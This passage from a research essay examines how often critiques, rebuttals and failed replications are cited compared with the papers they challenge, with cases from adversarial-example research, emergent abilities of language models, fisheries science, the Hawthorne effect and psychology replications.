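He also made a dataset with no fragile patterns to exploit. Each image was all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The cause here is overfitting, which is a bug.

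Nakkiran concluded that both explanations are true, since the standard attack finds features but bugs are also plentiful. The original team agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They had not meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, and they promised to make this explicit in the paper. Their thesis was that fixing bugs will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, and the reply doesn't contradict it.

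The reply therefore qualifies the original more than it refutes it. That was still useful, because the original's title suggests that adversarial examples are never bugs, and its abstract says that they "can be directly attributed to the presence of non-robust features". A paper that cites the original as proof that all adversarial examples are features would be citing it uncritically.

### Fifty to one

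In their 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues report that Nakkiran's reply to the paper by Ilyas and colleagues has 2% as many citations as the original. The original had a head start of only three months, which explains very little of the difference. Paper Digest's March 2026 ranking lists it as the eleventh most influential paper of NeurIPS 2019.

Schaeffer and colleagues blame the venue for how little notice the reply received. It appeared in *Distill*, an online journal they describe as respected and peer-reviewed but less visible than the large conferences. A journal comment also can't win a conference's paper award. Other researchers can reuse Nakkiran's construction, but probably few need it for their own work.

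The 2% figure may understate the attention the objection received. *Distill* had invited researchers to comment on the original, and it published Nakkiran's reply as one of six comments in a discussion article. The whole discussion, the individual comments and the original team's response have separate citation details. An author acknowledging the debate may cite the whole discussion, and a count for Nakkiran's comment alone would miss that.

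Citing the discussion would often have strengthened the case for the original paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Nakkiran was sceptical at first but replicated the experiment and found that it worked under many variations. Another commenter, Gabriel Goh, replicated it independently, and none of the commenters reported a failed attempt. Papers that don't cite the discussion omit these replications as well as a qualification to the original.

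### Nine defences against adversarial examples

A year before this exchange, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all presented as protecting a classifier even from an attacker with full access to it. The paper excluded defences with mathematical guarantees. Seven of the nine depended on the same weakness. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits on pixel changes set in the original papers.

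Attackers usually search for adversarial examples by calculating a gradient, which shows how each pixel should change to push the classifier towards the wrong answer. A defence can spoil this calculation without making the classifier any harder to mislead. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, 0.32 and 0.33 both become 0.3. A tiny change then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search gets stuck, but a slightly larger change would still reach the classifier.

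For defences of this type, Athalye and colleagues applied the rounding as usual when classifying an image but ignored it when calculating the gradient. If $g$ is the defence's processing step and $f$ the classifier, the approximation at an image $\hat{x}$ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This works because $g$ changes the image very little. Where a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

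One successful attack is enough to disprove a claim of security, so the result is a refutation in the strict sense. Accuracy on attacked images fell to between 0% and 9% for the six broken defences and to 55% for the partially broken one. These figures are for the defences alone, although some of the papers had combined them with adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples. Both defences without the weakness used adversarial training, and for at least one of them the attacks did not contradict the paper's claims.

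The critique won a best paper award at ICML, according to a blog review with the same title, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018). Athalye and colleagues released code for all the defences and for their own attacks. They also listed warning signs that anyone could check for in a new defence. For example, if random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none, the search is probably not working properly.

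Paper Digest ranks the paper by Athalye and colleagues third among the most influential ICML 2018 papers, so it very likely has more citations than most of the defences it broke. The ranking doesn't show the size of the gap, because the defences appeared at another conference. Measuring it would require a separate citation count for each defence, taken from the same database and starting in February 2018, when the critique came out.

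Even then, the critique would have an advantage because it covers so many originals. Suppose each of the seven weak defences had 200 citing papers, with no overlap, and half of those papers also cited the critique. The critique would get 700 citations, and the gap for each defence would be 200/700, or about 0.29. The critique would seem far more widely cited than each defence, even though half of the papers citing the defences did not mention it. With sparse autoencoders the effect is reversed, because several critiques share the citations.

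### Fame did not end the mistakes

The award and the citations did not quickly improve how researchers evaluated defences. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers soon showed that most papers proposing defences were incorrect. They thought the difficulty of testing security was a large part of the problem, and gave detailed advice on how to test it.

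The problem persisted in 2024, when *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reported on another defence that had looked promising. A standard automated attack succeeded on at most 52% of the images in one dataset, but an attack adapted to the defence succeeded on more than 85% without any new technique.

The critics, Schaeffer and colleagues, say they first reported that the defence was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. One bug let each stage of the attack use the full permitted change, so a three-stage attack could alter pixels by three times the limit. The corrected paper still finds only slight robustness. But anyone who had cited the first version as a refutation would have been relying on faulty experiments, which can't be seen from a citation count.

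### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that small language models lack and large ones have. In the typical graph, performance stays at the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs well above it. Multi-step reasoning is a common example. If abilities appear this way, developers can't predict from small models what a larger one will be able to do.

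*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is $p^{10}$.

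| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

A rise in $p$ from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the score from about 11% to 60%, although the model gets only 1.5 more tokens right on average. If successively larger models moved steadily down the first column, a graph of the last column would stay near zero and then rise sharply, while a graph of the middle column would be a straight line. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 30 tokens, the same rise in $p$ lifts the score from 0.1% to 21%.

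The table only illustrates the mechanism, because real errors are not independent. One wrong digit early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong. The jump in the strict score did happen, and for some purposes only the strict score matters, since a computer program with one wrong token may not run at all. The critique undermines the conclusions people drew from the jump, that something abrupt happened inside the model and that nobody could have foreseen it. Anyone who had measured $p$ in the smaller models and seen it rising steadily could have calculated roughly when the strict score would rise sharply.

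The critique narrows the original claim. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledged that some genuine discontinuities could exist. Some readers drop this caveat. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), the ReFORM Reading Group's slides for a Stanford discussion of the critique, gives the critics' answer to whether emergence is real as "no".

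### An award and a reusable test

NeurIPS gave the critique one of its outstanding paper awards in 2023. The critique's lead author, Rylan Schaeffer, is also the lead author of the position paper, in which he and his colleagues complain about the low visibility of critiques. They concede that conferences sometimes accept critiques and even give them prizes, but argue that critiques have a harder time in review. They admit that their evidence for this is mostly anecdotal.

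The critique also provides a simple test, which is to score the same answers with partial credit and see whether the jump remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking the choice of metric first in any claim of emergence, then checking whether the jump remains when the prompt is changed or when easy and hard questions are examined separately.

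The critique has nearly 300 citations in *NeurIPS 2023*, an undated list of that conference's papers by citation count, which is more than most papers on the list have. Working out the citation gap would also require a count of citations to Wei and colleagues from the same database, starting when the critique appeared in 2023.

Six texts from June 2025 to October 2026 discuss emergent abilities, and all of them raise the objection about metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, presents the original claim in one paragraph and the critique in the next. People who write about emergence itself almost certainly know about the dispute. Papers that cite Wei and colleagues only in passing, for the general point that larger models can do more, may well omit the objection, and there are probably many more papers of this kind.

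### The case for abrupt change

Some later work defends the original claim. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and others that compared models by pre-training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) instead of by size. On certain tasks, performance rose only once the loss fell below a threshold, even when it was measured with continuous metrics. Du and others proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

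Others have found abrupt changes while a single model is training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Olsson and others on 34 models. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. Induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict the same continuation, formed at the same time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures shifted at the same point in the training of small models.

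These training results show that sudden change can happen without a misleading metric, but they don't directly support Wei and colleagues, who compared models of different sizes. Each model could change abruptly during training while the finished models still improved smoothly with size. The study by Du and others is a more direct answer because it compares models using continuous metrics.

Another explanation doesn't depend on metrics. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the argument that larger models are predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt, and that training them to follow instructions also helps. The dispute is still open for at least some tasks, so citing Wei and colleagues despite the critique is not necessarily a mistake, but a citation that treats the abruptness as settled is uncritical.

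### Doc2Vec and the critique without a paper

Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, though its second author publicly doubted the other author's results. For years, the objections were in online comments, so there was no published critique whose citations could be compared with Doc2Vec's. Schaeffer and colleagues cite posts from 2014, 2015 and 2024, and credit Raff and Farris with piecing the story together in 2023, nine years after the original paper.

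Until then, the citation gap was undefined. This doesn't make Doc2Vec the worst case of neglect, because people who use the method can check whether it works on their own documents, and it may work well even if nobody can reproduce the original paper's scores. A citation is uncritical only if it relies on those scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that a reader could dismiss such evidence as hearsay, since no independent expert has reviewed it.

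Some critiques never become papers. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten the standard one only because its developers had tuned the standard one badly. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because he believed the research community would not value one.

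## Published rebuttals and critical letters in other sciences

Many scientific journals, unlike machine learning conferences, have a regular place for critiques. They publish critical letters, which are short articles that challenge a paper in the same journal, under headings such as "comment" or "matters arising". Each letter identifies the paper it challenges, so researchers can collect thousands of these pairs and compare their citations.

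### Three thousand letters

*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) did this for more than 3,000 letters about nearly 2,800 papers. The letters came from the general science journals *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, and from the *Physical Review* family of physics journals. The researchers chose prominent journals because any effect of criticism should be easiest to see there. They left out papers later retracted.

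Critics tended to write about papers that were cited more than similar papers. Chen and colleagues ranked each criticized paper by its citations in the first three years, compared with papers from the same journal, field and period. If critics had picked their targets at random, the average percentile would be 50. It was about 67 in the three general journals, 54 in *Physical Review Letters* and 59 in the other physics journals.

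Chen and colleagues matched each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal and field, of similar age and with nearly the same number of citations when the critical letter appeared. They did this because citations rise and fall as a paper ages, so comparing a single paper's citations before and after a letter would be misleading. They then compared how fast the two papers' citation counts grew, using a growth ratio. A paper with 10 citations when the letter appeared and 40 three years later has a growth ratio of 4.

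In *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review Letters*, the criticised papers and their matches did not differ significantly. In the other physics journals, citations to the criticised papers grew slightly faster, but the difference would not be significant under a stricter statistical test. Researchers whose papers were criticised also kept publishing and being cited at about the same rate as comparable researchers.

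The letters may still have had an effect. There were only about 150 pairs for *Nature*, and citations to the criticised papers seem to have grown a little more slowly under every matching rule Chen and colleagues tried. The difference was significant under the loosest rule, although looser matching makes the comparison less reliable. The main analysis stops three years after the letter, whereas the small loss of citations that Catalini and colleagues found in immunology took at least eight years to appear.

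Matching also can't rule out that the letters reduced citations. The criticised papers had attracted more news coverage and social media attention than their matches, so without the letters they might have been cited more often than their matches, rather than about equally. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for how provocative a paper was.

### Unseen, unconvincing or beside the point

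In the first years after a letter appeared, about 10% of the papers citing a criticised article also cited the letter if the article was in the general journals, and about 15% did if it was in the physics journals. Both shares exclude self-citations and declined with time. By the arithmetic of the first section, a 10% share means a citation gap of at most about 10 to 1, and a 15% share means at most about 7 to 1.

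Chen and colleagues consider several explanations. Some researchers may have read the letter and decided not to cite the original, but then the criticised papers should have received fewer citations than their matches. Others may have read the letter and found it unconvincing, or cited the original for something the letter didn't affect. Chen and colleagues prefer the explanation that researchers never saw the letter.

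They argue that authors who knew about a letter would usually cite it for context, even if they disagreed with it. They also doubt that the letters were too weak to matter. One member of the team read 214 of them and judged that 90% of those in *Nature* and 95% of those in *Science* cast doubt on a factual claim in the original. For *PNAS*, the study gives inconsistent figures of 65%, 73% and 75%. About two thirds of the letters in *Nature* and *Science* contained new evidence, such as a reanalysis of the data, compared with 38% in *PNAS*. The citation results were much the same in all three journals, as one would expect if few people read the letters.

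However, readers of a critical letter may have good reason to remain undecided, because the original authors often publish a reply. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined 58 published critiques. The original authors had replied to 44 of them, and in 41 of these replies they insisted that their conclusions were unchanged. Only two critiques led to a correction. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) surveyed authors and the people who had published comments on their work in the *American Economic Review*, and found that the two sides often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood.

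Replies can't explain much of the lack of attention to the letters in Chen and colleagues' data, though, because the replies received even less. The letters received far fewer tweets and news mentions than the papers they criticised.

The pattern of who cites the letters supports the visibility explanation. Chen and colleagues used a language model to convert paper titles into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar topics. For each criticised paper, they then ranked all the papers citing it from least to most similar in topic. The papers that also cited the letter had an average rank of 59 out of 100 for *Nature* and *Science*, 58 for *PNAS*, and 53 for both groups of physics journals. Specialists were more likely than outsiders to cite the letter, presumably because they were more likely to come across it. The difference was smaller in physics, where most readers are specialists.

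This is a modest relationship, since 50 would mean none. It also fits the explanation that outsiders cite the paper for something other than the contested claim. An ecologist who cites a climate paper in an opening sentence may have no use for a letter about its statistics, even after reading it. Separating the two explanations requires checking whether the outsiders rely on the contested claim.

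### Fisheries and the year 2048

In 2011, Banobi and colleagues published a smaller but more detailed study of how later papers cited seven fisheries papers from *Nature* and *Science* that other scientists had rebutted in print. According to F1000's blog post about the study, *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), the seven originals had 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals had 323.

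The originals' 2,982 citations outnumber the rebuttals' 323 by about 9 to 1, but the figure people usually quote from the study is 17 to 1, which compares average citations per year. There were more than three rebuttals for each original, so comparing averages makes the gap look larger than comparing totals does. Neither ratio measures the citation gap exactly, because the 2,982 probably include citations from before the rebuttals appeared, and the 323 may count the same paper several times.

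The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) reports that only 5% of later papers' citations to the originals were critical. Papers that cited a rebuttal were generally neutral about the original, while the rest accepted it uncritically. Banobi and colleagues had expected opinion to turn against the originals over time, but support held steady or grew, and the originals were cited as often as before. They wrote that they "offer only discouragement" to anyone who believes that science corrects itself.

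The study is probably too pessimistic, because a later paper can accept the original without relying on its contested claim. One of the originals, by Worm and others in 2006, was mainly about how the loss of marine species reduces the benefits people get from the sea. It also extended a trend line to project that all the species then being fished would collapse by 2048. The press release emphasised this date, and ten rebuttals followed. Worm and his leading critic, Ray Hilborn, later worked together on an assessment that found fishing was at or below sustainable levels in seven of ten well-studied ecosystems.

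Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, read the passages citing Worm and others in 664 papers. Of these papers, 73 (11%) mentioned the 2048 projection, about 40% cited the link between biodiversity and its benefits, and 39% cited the collapse of fisheries in general. At most 11% of the papers could therefore have cited the contested claim uncritically if that claim is the projection, or 39% if it is any statement about collapsing fisheries.

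Papers that repeated the projection tended to come from people less likely to know about the dispute. It appeared in 28% of single-author papers but in only one of 57 papers with ten or more authors. It also appeared in 18% of papers from journals outside biology, fisheries and policy, such as business, religion and nutrition journals. The original researchers cited their paper in 55 later papers and mentioned 2048 in only one.

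For this paper, two of the explanations seem to apply, each to different people. Most authors cited it for something other than the projection, and many of those who repeated the projection had probably not heard of the rebuttals, though the evidence that they hadn't is indirect. A striking date is also more useful to someone writing about business or nutrition than to a marine ecologist, regardless of what either has read. Branch was not a neutral observer, since he had written one of the rebuttals and later joined the assessment by Worm and Hilborn.

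### How rare negative citations are

A rebuttal with few citations could still change a field if later authors criticised the original themselves, but they seldom do. As noted in the first section, Catalini and colleagues classified 2.4% of citations in an immunology journal as negative. Only 7.1% of the papers cited in that journal over ten years received even one negative citation there.

In the first five years after a paper appeared, its negative citations were more likely to come from the same discipline and from people linked to its authors through earlier collaborations. They were less likely to come from scientists working within 150 miles, perhaps because it is awkward to criticise a local colleague in print or because neighbours can raise objections in person. The links by discipline and collaboration fit the visibility explanation, since someone has to know a paper well to notice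 what is wrong with it. Catalini and colleagues suggest that negative citations may go unnoticed, but they also consider that criticism may refine a finding without making it less useful.

In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) searched about four million articles from many fields for sentences that cite other work and contain phrases signaling disagreement, such as "no consensus" or "controversy". They found that 0.31% of citing sentences matched. The rate was highest in the social sciences and humanities, at 0.61%, and lowest in mathematics and computer science, at 0.06%.

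The true rates are certainly higher, because Lamers and colleagues kept only the search phrases that correctly identified disagreement at least 80% of the time and so missed criticism phrased differently. Catalini and colleagues checked 2,860 citations in mathematics papers by hand and classified 1.7% as negative, almost 30 times the rate Lamers and colleagues found for mathematics and computer science. The two studies also define criticism differently, and Lamers and colleagues used only one publisher's journals, which leaves out the conferences where most machine learning research appears. Still, at either rate, a reader is unlikely to learn of a dispute from a randomly chosen paper that cites the original.

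### Citing a critique in support of what it criticises

Banobi and colleagues had to add an unplanned category for papers that cited a rebuttal as though it agreed with the original. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, found this on a much larger scale when they studied three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. The name comes from factory experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. Critics dispute whether those experiments showed the effect and whether the concept is clear enough to be useful.

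Letrud and Hernes read 613 articles that cite one of the critiques and recorded the position each article took on the effect.

| Critique | Articles | Affirm the effect | Neutral | Reject it | Cite the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 277 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
| Jones, 1992 | 140 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 196 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |
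| Total | 613 | 468 | 105 | 40 | 404 |

About two thirds of the articles cited a critique as if it supported the effect. Jones had concluded that there was "slender or no evidence" of the effect in the factory's main experiment, but 60 articles cited him as support for it.

The last column includes some mild cases. Most of these articles cited a critique while explaining how a new study tried to avoid the Hawthorne effect, and Letrud and Hernes counted that as support. Some may have cited it only as a reference for the term. Franke and Kaul's paper was mainly a statistical reanalysis of the factory data and dealt with the effect only briefly, so it was easy to misread. But someone who reads only the citing article would get the wrong impression of what the critics had concluded.

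Misreadings like these make the co-citation share a weaker sign of awareness. Some of the 10% to 15% who cited the letters in Chen and colleagues' data may have misunderstood them. In a post about their work, *Debunk or bust*, Letrud and Hernes suggest that critics might reduce the problem by choosing different titles. Wickström and Bendix's title is a question about what the original Hawthorne studies actually showed, and an author who read no further could easily mistake the paper for an introduction to the effect.

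Letrud and Hernes also point out that readers who accept a critique may not show up in citation data. Someone who no longer believes in the Hawthorne effect has little reason to mention it, or to cite the paper that changed their mind. *Ten Simple Rules for Writing a Reply Paper* similarly says that when a reply settles a question, few people cite the reply or the original paper afterward. The papers that still cite a critique would then overrepresent people who missed its point.

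This is plausible for some critiques, but it can't be the usual outcome for letters in prominent journals. If many readers had quietly stopped citing the criticised papers, those papers should have received fewer citations than their matches in Chen and colleagues' comparison, and they didn't. Nobody has made a similar comparison for the Hawthorne effect, so we don't know how many readers quietly stopped citing it.

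### Letters compared with conference papers

Most of the machine learning critiques in the earlier sections are full papers, whereas letters are much shorter. Hardwicke and colleagues checked the rules of 330 leading journals in 22 disciplines and found that 37% accepted no critiques. Among journals that set limits, the median word limit was 1,000 words and the median deadline was 12 weeks after the original paper appeared. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of up to 175 words, submitted within three weeks. Of the 58 published critiques in the study, 51 contained no new data or analysis, although more than half came from clinical medicine, where the limits are strictest.

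Neither the 2018 saliency critique nor the attacks on nine defences could have fitted into a letter. Both papers also included reusable tests, while a letter usually contains nothing to cite except its objection. A full conference paper should therefore be cited more than a letter making the same point, and 10% to 15% is a poor forecast of its co-citation share. The fisheries study weakly supports this. Rebuttals in *Nature* and *Science* averaged 1.7 pages and those in other journals 7.2 pages, and the longer ones were more likely to be cited. But the other journals were also more specialised, so length may not be the reason.

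Letters also have the advantage that journals often link them to the paper they criticise. Chen and colleagues used these links to find the targets of letters in *Nature* and *PNAS*. The closest equivalent in machine learning is a public comment on OpenReview, the website where the ICLR conference handles its submissions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue in a position paper that few people see these comments and that they carry little weight. In their example, Schaeffer himself alleged in a comment that contrary evidence had been suppressed in a submission, and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, rejected the submission. The conference then overruled the area chair and selected the paper for a spotlight presentation. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that such stories probably have another side.

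Among the machine learning cases, Nakkiran's comment in *Distill* is the most like a letter. It has 2% as many citations as the original, so its co-citation share can hardly be above 2%, well below the figure for letters in *Nature* or *Science*. The critique of contrast-consistent search is a full paper, but its share is at most 8%, based on rough citation counts. These cases don't suggest that machine learning does better than other sciences, but two are too few to show that it does worse.

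The finding about specialists is more likely than the percentages to apply to machine learning, because it depends on how people come across papers rather than on the format of the critique. If it does apply, that is another reason to think the small samples of papers on contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders overstate how often authors cite the critiques.

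## Failed replications in psychology, economics and machine learning

A replication repeats a study to see whether the result appears again, so a failed one is harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion than a critical letter is. The evidence on whether failed replications reduce citations looks contradictory. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated, and kept their lead after the failure. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed their data and found no such lead. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, estimated that a failed replication reduces a psychology paper's citations by about 14%.

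Some of the conflict comes from confusing whether unreliable papers have a citation advantage from the start with whether they have a citation penalty once people know they failed to replicate. If papers that fail get 40 citations a year both before and after the failure is known, while papers that replicate get 25, the failed papers have an advantage but no penalty. If the failed papers instead drop from 25 to 20 while the others stay at 25, the difference is entirely a penalty. Total citations at the end of the period combine the two effects.

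An advantage can keep the citation gap wide even when there is a penalty.

### Eighty papers from three projects

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used three projects in which teams had repeated experiments published in leading journals during set periods, so the replicators had not simply picked papers they distrusted. The sample contained 41 psychology papers, 18 economics papers and 21 social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the 80 failed to replicate, meaning the replication did not find a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

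On Google Scholar, papers that failed to replicate averaged 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than papers that replicated (about 16 more a year). The estimated difference was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*. In the psychology project alone it was small and not statistically significant, so the overall result seems to depend a good deal on the other two projects, which supplied only 39 papers.

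The lead shrank by about 1.2 citations a year after the replications appeared, but the change was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a decrease of 3.1 to an increase of 0.6. These data are therefore evidence against a large penalty but can't rule out a modest one. They also cover only one to four full years of later citations, because the projects published their results in 2015, 2016 and 2018.

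Before the replications, researchers bet on the outcomes in prediction markets and forecast them fairly well, and the papers they doubted had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that unreliable papers are cited more because reviewers and editors apply lower standards to interesting results. They could not test this, since they had no data on rejected papers. Another possible explanation is that surprising results attract attention and are more often wrong, even if reviewers and editors hold them to the same standards.

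### What Raff's model changes

Raff used 139 papers because he could not determine how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had arrived at 80. They probably used only the 41 psychology papers for which someone had run a prediction market. Including all 100 papers from the psychology project gives 139.

He objected to their statistical model, a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. In these data the mean was 438 citations and the variance 504,639. When a few papers have thousands of citations, a chance difference can appear statistically significant in such a model.

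He also objected to pooling fields with different citation rates. Suppose every psychology paper had 100 citations and every paper in *Nature* or *Science* had 500, whether or not it replicated. About 39 of the 100 psychology papers replicated, as did 13 of the 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Across both groups, the papers that replicated would average 200 citations and the others 146, even though replication made no difference to citations within either group.

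Both objections are weaker against the 2021 study than they first appear. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors in their main analysis, a common remedy for excess variance, and gave each project its own baseline. Pooling in the example makes the replicable papers look more cited, which is the opposite of what Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found.

Raff reran a simple pooled analysis six times, varying the statistical model and the citation database and sometimes adding medical papers. He never found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more. He found no clear relationship between replication and citations with Google Scholar, but replicable papers had more citations with Semantic Scholar. The two databases agreed closely on the papers' yearly citation counts, so he took the conflicting results as a sign that the pooled analysis was unreliable.

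His own model predicts a paper's citations year by year instead of its total. Leaving out some details, the expected number for paper $i$ in year $t$ is

$$\mu_{i,t} = e^{\,b_f + \beta_f r_i}\; g^{\max(t-s,\,0)}$$

$b_f$ sets the baseline for the paper's field, and $r_i$ is 1 if the paper replicated and 0 if it failed. The number to estimate is $\beta_f$, which is positive if replicable papers in that field get more citations. The growth factor $g$ and the delay $s$ describe how a paper's yearly citations change with age. A paper that starts at 10 citations a year, with a delay of two years and a growth factor of 1.2, gets 12 in year three and 14.4 in year four. If $\beta_f$ is 0.1, a paper that replicated gets about 10.5% more citations each year than an otherwise identical paper that failed.

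The model draws $g$ and $s$ from a shared set of patterns, but replicable and failed papers can follow these patterns in different proportions. It could therefore detect that citations to failed papers tend to decline sooner. It also allows the variance to exceed the mean.

Raff found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or the *Nature* and *Science* project. In medicine, replicable papers had more citations. The papers that failed to replicate did not have noticeably different citation patterns over time.

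With 18 economics papers and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, finding no relationship is weak evidence that none exists. The model also doesn't include the date of the replication, so it can't test for a penalty by comparing citations before and after a failure, though it is easy to misread as such a test because it tracks citations over time. It mainly addresses the advantage, where the disagreement is fairly narrow. Neither study shows a clear advantage in psychology, and they differ over the other 39 papers.

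### Machine learning and other fields

Raff applied the same approach to machine learning papers that he had tried to reproduce himself. The papers he could reproduce received citations at a higher rate, as did papers with public code. Papers whose citation rate multiplied within a few years were also more common among the reproducible ones.

This was one person's record, and he chose many of the papers out of personal interest. He also warned that "not reproducible by this author" does not mean nobody could reproduce them. But the result is plausible, because a method that works as described is easier to build on, which produces method-use citations.

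Raff's data can't show whether machine learning papers are cited less after they fail to reproduce. He withheld the titles when he first released the data, partly to protect junior authors, so researchers deciding what to cite couldn't know which papers had failed. A paper can also be reproducible in his sense and still misinterpret its result. For example, the accuracy figures for contrast-consistent search held up, but critics disputed the explanation for them.

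*Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that reproducible mathematical models in biology from 2013 to 2020 also received more citations, by an average of 3.4, or about 30%. The evidence was weaker when the period was extended back to 2010. Biologists can reuse these models much as machine learning researchers reuse code, so method-use citations may again explain the difference.

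*Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) examined 89 clinical studies with more than 2,000 citations each. Only 24 had a suitable replication, and 20 of those held up. This is reassuring about famous trials, but without a comparison group of less-cited trials, it can't show whether citation counts and reliability are correlated.

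*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. Together, these studies give little reason to believe that unreliable papers are generally cited more, though the 2021 result may hold for striking social science in prestigious journals.

### Do citations fall after a failure?

Clark and colleagues studied 228 psychology papers that had all failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number expected from the usual rise and fall as papers age. They did not compare them with papers that replicated, since the two groups may differ in other ways. The failures came at different times after publication, which helps to separate their effect from that of ageing. The model predicted an average of 20.82 citations after a failure, compared with 24.09 without one.

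The decline grew with time. In the main model, the expected value of one plus the yearly citation count, $k$ years after the failure, is multiplied by

$$e^{-0.146 - 0.094k}$$

This is a fall of about 21% after one year and 41% after four, so the estimated later decline is larger than the 14% average. The later figures are very uncertain, though. Clark and colleagues tried several other models, whose coefficients imply falls of about 16% to 51% after four years.

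This design cannot separate the effect of the failed replication from anything else that made these papers less popular at about the same time. Clark and colleagues mention related studies and growing criticism of older research methods as possible causes. Both are likely candidates, because psychologists were arguing about the reliability of their whole field during these years.

*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) examined 98 psychology papers from 2008 whose replications were published in 2015. It compared citations of papers that failed to replicate with citations of those that replicated, to control for changes that affected both groups. Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to successful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) found little evidence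 of any change in 95 cases from the same replication project. The two studies cover largely the same papers, so the second adds little independent evidence.

The psychology studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If a sample of about 100 papers is too small to distinguish a 5% to 9% fall in citations from no fall, it may also be too small to distinguish it from a 14% fall. A fall of roughly 5% to 15% in the first few years after a failed replication would fit most of the evidence, and would be small enough to go undetected in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's comparison.

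Citations don't seem to fall much further when a replication strongly contradicts the original finding. *Citation patterns following a strongly contradictory replication result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined four prominent multi-laboratory replications that clearly outweighed the original findings. Clark and colleagues summarise the result as small declines in favourable citations and small increases in unfavourable ones. Total citation counts can hide some of this response, because critical and favourable citations count equally.

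### Economics

Evidence of a citation penalty is weaker in economics. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) collected 204 replicated studies, 111 of which the replicators judged refuted. It matched these with unreplicated papers that had nearly the same number of citations in each year before the replication. For a study with 4, 6 and 10 citations in successive years, a paper with 4, 7 and 9 would be a better match than one with 2, 6 and 12, although all three total 20.

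They then checked whether refuted studies did worse relative to their matches than studies with confirmed or mixed results. They found no citation penalty after three or five years, and most of their estimates were slightly positive. Replicated studies of every kind gained about 0.5 to 2 citations a year relative to their matches. The replication may have drawn attention to them, or replicators may be good at choosing papers that are about to become popular.

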